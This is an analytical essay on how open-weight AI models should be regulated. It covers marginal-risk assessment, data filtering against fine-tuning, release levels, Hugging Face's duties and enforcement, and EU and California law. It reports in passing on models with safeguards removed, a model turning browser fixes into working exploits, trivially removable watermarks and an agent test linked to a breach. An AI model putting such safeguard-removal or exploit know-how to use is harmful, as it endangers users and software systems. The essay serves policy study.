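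There is little sign so far that frontier rules make open release harder. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024, but the dispute was mainly about data protection law, which has no compute threshold. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. The rules could still be deterring some open releases in the United States without widening that gap, since the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

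### Weights that nobody can recall

When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. None of this works on weights that people have already downloaded. Supporters of the open-weight developers now acknowledge this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement urging Washington not to restrict open models, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control of the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Hugging Face and Mozilla were among its 25 original signatories in July 2026. By August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

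The 2024 letter also cited this loss of control, as a reason not to hold developers responsible for modified copies. It is just as good a reason to test a model thoroughly before release, since the developer can't recall it afterward. The July signatories replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix faults in an open model. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 during the July breach supports the point about defenders. Neither point shows that developers should be free to release models without testing them first.

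A fair comparison depends on how much danger open weights add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Jernite and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor first describes a specific threat, then estimates how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences work. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies skipped some of these steps. They judged the added risk to be considerable for non-consensual intimate images but low, at the time, for finding software vulnerabilities.

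The answer for software may have changed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM 5.3, a later model in the same series, turned security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. We would need to know whether closed models would have refused the task, and whether skilled attackers could have done it as cheaply without AI, before calling all of this marginal risk. Mozilla can reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

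A marginal-risk test compares each new open model with those people can already download. Every release may seem to add little danger while the total keeps growing, so regulators would need to track the total as well.

EleutherAI has also worked on making open weights harder to misuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood.

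That weakens the claim that an open developer can give no assurance about modified copies. In 2024 the California committee worried about fine-tuning on 200,000 tokens, and these models withstood 1,500 times as many. The two figures measure different things, since changing how a model responds takes less training than teaching it biology. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and filtering is poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, which draw on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A developer that filters its data could reasonably promise that its model will be hard to adapt for one kind of harm, but not that every copy will be safe.

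### Would Amodei's proposals cover open weights?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the July statement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout, and critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that he opposed a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

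He disagreed with the signatories about defence. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

Amodei's November proposals are more demanding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under these proposals, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, government could block a release or even a training run. Amodei would also base limits on what a model can do and how well its developer has secured it, rather than capping compute. This moves him closer to Hugging Face and Cohere, which have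 both criticised fixed compute thresholds.

The five principles would apply whether or not a developer keeps its weights private. Together with Amodei's July position, this means they would cover an American company that published the weights of a frontier model, but probably not EleutherAI or a university. Whether they would cover a company whose open model was four months behind the leaders depends on where the law sets the frontier. Chinese developers would be largely out of reach, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work.

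The same test could lead to different decisions on open and closed releases. A regulator might let a company sell monitored access to a model with some dangerous abilities, because the company could withdraw that access, but still refuse to let it publish the weights. That would make open release harder at the frontier, though for a reason specific to the model. Congress has not yet taken up the plan. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill would need the signature of President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

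## What would they regulate instead, and which duties do they accept?

Hugging Face would base duties on how a developer releases a model, who can then use it, and for what. Its most detailed work is on release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let more people examine and shape a system but leave the developer less able to stop misuse.

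### Six levels of release

At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the system, and in some cases outsiders don't know it exists. One of Solaiman's examples is Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in a paper but did not release. Outsiders can't misuse such a model, but they can't study it either, and the company may publish only flattering examples.

In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and studies the effects between stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Stability AI tried something similar with Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a version on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

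With hosted access, people use the model through a web page or app, as with the image generator Midjourney. The company can block users, but outsiders can do little more than enter requests and look at the results. API access, which OpenAI chose for GPT-3, lets programmers send requests from their own software and sometimes fine-tune the model. Researchers can test the model more systematically than with hosted access, and the company can still monitor use and limit the rate of requests.

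A downloadable model, such as Meta's OPT-175B, includes its weights but lacks some other components, often the training data. Researchers can examine it closely, but users can also remove its safety controls without the developer knowing. Fully open systems, such as BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-J, also include the data, code and documentation, so outsiders can trace a bias to its source in the data or reuse the parts to build something harmful.

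Developers can also restrict access to approved applicants, which is called gating. Gating works better for hosted models than for downloadable ones, because an approved researcher who downloads the weights can share them. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers.

The gradient helps developers choose how to release a model, but it doesn't assign legal duties to each level or measure how dangerous a model is. A downloadable translation model and a downloadable model that could help design a virus are at the same level, so a law based on the gradient would still need some test of capability or use.

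### Who can really use a model

Two years later, Solaiman (2025) argued in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that the choice between open and closed release matters less than whether people can use a model in practice. That depends on what it costs to run, how easy it is to operate, and how useful it is to a particular group, for example because it works in their language.

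Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, but few can run it. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than thirty times the memory of a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes. ChatGPT's weights are private, but anyone who can type can use it, so a closed chatbot can spread an ability further than published weights do. Solaiman's example of the danger is the man who used ChatGPT to help plan an attack in January 2025, when he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas.

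The bombing shows that someone without technical training can use a chatbot, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot added to what he could have found elsewhere. Hugging Face rightly asks the same question about open weights. Models can also become more accessible after release, because volunteers compress large models to fit on smaller machines and cloud companies sell access to models that few customers could run themselves. A developer who publishes weights therefore can't reliably predict who will use them.

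### Duties set by use and deployment

In its 2024 response to the NTIA, Hugging Face said that mandates should depend on "contextual use case and mode of deployment", including whether a model serves research or business. It also accepted several duties, which would fall on different people.

| Duty | Who would carry it out | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that a system uses AI | Organisations that deploy AI | Putting the system into service |
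| Meet "robust transparency requirements" | Companies selling AI products | Commercial sale |
| Report which reproducible evaluations they have run, voluntarily at first | Developers | Crossing a threshold yet to be defined |
| Undergo extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits | Organisations that run models with a great deal of cloud computing | The model's size or its number of users |
| Meet procurement requirements | Government agencies | Buying or using AI |

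Hugging Face also favoured a software bill of materials for AI, a list of components that would identify which version of which model is inside a product. If someone found a flaw in that model, its users would know they were affected. Model cards are one example of transparency about the models themselves. The 2019 paper that introduced them recommended that developers report a model's performance separately for different groups, such as people of different ages or skin types.

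The cloud computing duty is also a size test, but it measures the computation used to run a model, not to train it. That amount depends on the model's size and how much people use it. If everyone uses the same number of tokens, running Llama 3.1 8B for 10 million people takes about as much computation as running the 405B version for 200,000. Cloud companies already measure computing to bill their customers, so a regulator could check the total. But the duty would miss copies that people run on their own machines, and Hugging Face did not say how much computing should trigger it. It did cite the EU's AI Office as a useful example, because the office can decide case by case which models might pose systemic risk.

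Starting with voluntary reports would let regulators learn before they set binding rules. But Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) point out in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that courts may use a voluntary standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and that government buyers and insurers may require it. A small developer could therefore face the costs of complying even if no legislature makes the standard law.

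Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed more than 80 comments to NIST on AI agents, which take actions such as running code or sending messages. Hugging Face's February 2026 response addressed all five groups of NIST's questions, including how to limit and monitor the settings in which agents operate. On controls, the commenters most often advised giving agents as few permissions as possible, isolating them from other systems and monitoring them as they work.

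Mitchell and three Hugging Face colleagues had taken a stronger position a year earlier, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control to an agent, and that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code without human limits. Duties could therefore also depend on an agent's autonomy, whatever the size of its model. Such a rule could also cover internal tests like the one that led to the July breach.

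### Hugging Face's own rules

Hugging Face applies some of these ideas to its own platform. In 2024 it told the NTIA that it required documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. It also let developers limit who could access their models, and removed or restricted models that broke its policies. It compared models built for harassment or non-consensual sexual images to malware, because their purpose is to cause harm.

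In one early case, Hugging Face restricted access to a model far too small for any frontier rule. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a notoriously abusive politics board on the website 4chan, then let the result post there more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and training it on about 400 billion tokens took roughly 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of the lowest European threshold.

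Most of these rules remain in place. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* still has sections on model cards and gated models. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the company's terms, shows that a version dated April 2025 was still in force in October 2026. That version bans all sexual material involving minors and requires users to reduce the risk of certain abuses before uploading anything. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts. It is less clear whether the company still enforces the 10,000-download rule.

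Enforcement against sexual deepfakes has been weak. In July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue about them in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The letter cites the watchdog AI Forensics, which tested Spaces, applications that people can run on Hugging Face through a web browser. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a picture of a clothed woman when given a six-word prompt. Among nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

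AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, to see what people would ask for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and more than 80% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. According to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, a French police reporting service and the country's media regulator.

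These findings damage Hugging Face's position more than the presence of harmful files on its servers does. A Space gives people hosted access to a working model, which is the kind of deployment Hugging Face wants to regulate. On Solaiman's gradient, hosted access is also easier to control than downloads. According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.

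That defence has some merit, since Huang counted 1 million applications on the platform and their creators write their own code. But Hugging Face could require safeguards on image editors before listing them, and check the popular ones first, without needing one filter for every application. Hassan asked Delangue to explain the separate roles of Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service provider in preventing misuse. A law based on deployment would have to divide responsibility among the same four parties.

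Rules based on a model's purpose are hard to apply too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the platform had more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without safeguards may have other uses, including security research. In October the company removed one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks but left up others with similar descriptions, and it did not explain the difference.

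### The trouble with measuring reach

A rule based on how many people use a system can cover small models that a training threshold misses. California already has one in its AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to label what their systems produce.

How widely an open-weight model has spread becomes known too late to trigger safety testing. Hugging Face's documentation rule had this weakness, because a model could have had 10,000 downloads before its developer had to explain what it was for. Late documentation still helps the next user, but testing for dangerous abilities is much less useful after 10,000 downloads.

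Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for particular files, so a program that reloads a model every night adds to the total each time. Other people can upload compressed or modified versions, each with its own count. A regulator could ask the companies that run a model how many users they have, but it would not learn about private copies.

After release, a host can still add a warning, direct users to a safer version, restrict access or remove the model. Hugging Face told the NTIA that such steps can drastically reduce a model's availability, though they are much less effective once people share the weights directly. Because hosts can take these steps, it is reasonable to give them continuing duties once a model reaches many people.

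### The costs of regulating use

Use-based rules can also burden open developers. The EU AI Act generally excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone puts them on the market or into service for a high-risk use. A separate exemption covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Suppose a university studying bias builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is exempt while the university uses it only for research. If the university publishes the tool and an employer adopts it, the university may have to show that it never offered the tool for recruitment.

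The Act limits this burden by exempting developers who publish free components, other than general-purpose models, from having to help the companies that build high-risk products from them. Volunteers still need to know whether the exemption covers them. Hugging Face published an open-source guide to the Act in December 2024 and has since worked with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla on guidance about the rules for general-purpose models.

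Some of those rules use compute thresholds to protect people who adapt models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $170,000 of computing at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Most fine-tuning costs far less, so a hobbyist can rely on the threshold instead of arguing about what the modified model is for.

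California's AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, amends the state's AI Transparency Act to place a duty on sites that host AI models. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download must not knowingly make available a system that fails to label its output as the act requires. The duty has no compute threshold, but the act requires these labels only from large providers, so it is debatable whether the duty covers models from small ones.

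Because of the word "knowingly", Hugging Face doesn't have to inspect every model it hosts, but it also has a reason to avoid finding violations. Compliance will be difficult for open models in any case. In the original release of Stable Diffusion, a user could turn off the invisible watermark by deleting one line of code. A host can check the version a developer uploads but can't ensure that downloaded copies keep their labels.

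Use-based rules have also been slower to take effect. The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models already apply. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027 for areas such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer that ranks applicants with Llama 3.1 8B therefore won't face those duties until December 2027, although discrimination and data protection law already applies.

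The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. Rules for recruitment or medicine require agreement on what counts as accurate data, adequate human oversight and acceptable error in each field, whereas a compute threshold requires one number and a method for counting. Hugging Face's approach is better aimed at the harms it describes, but regulators need more time and expertise to apply it.
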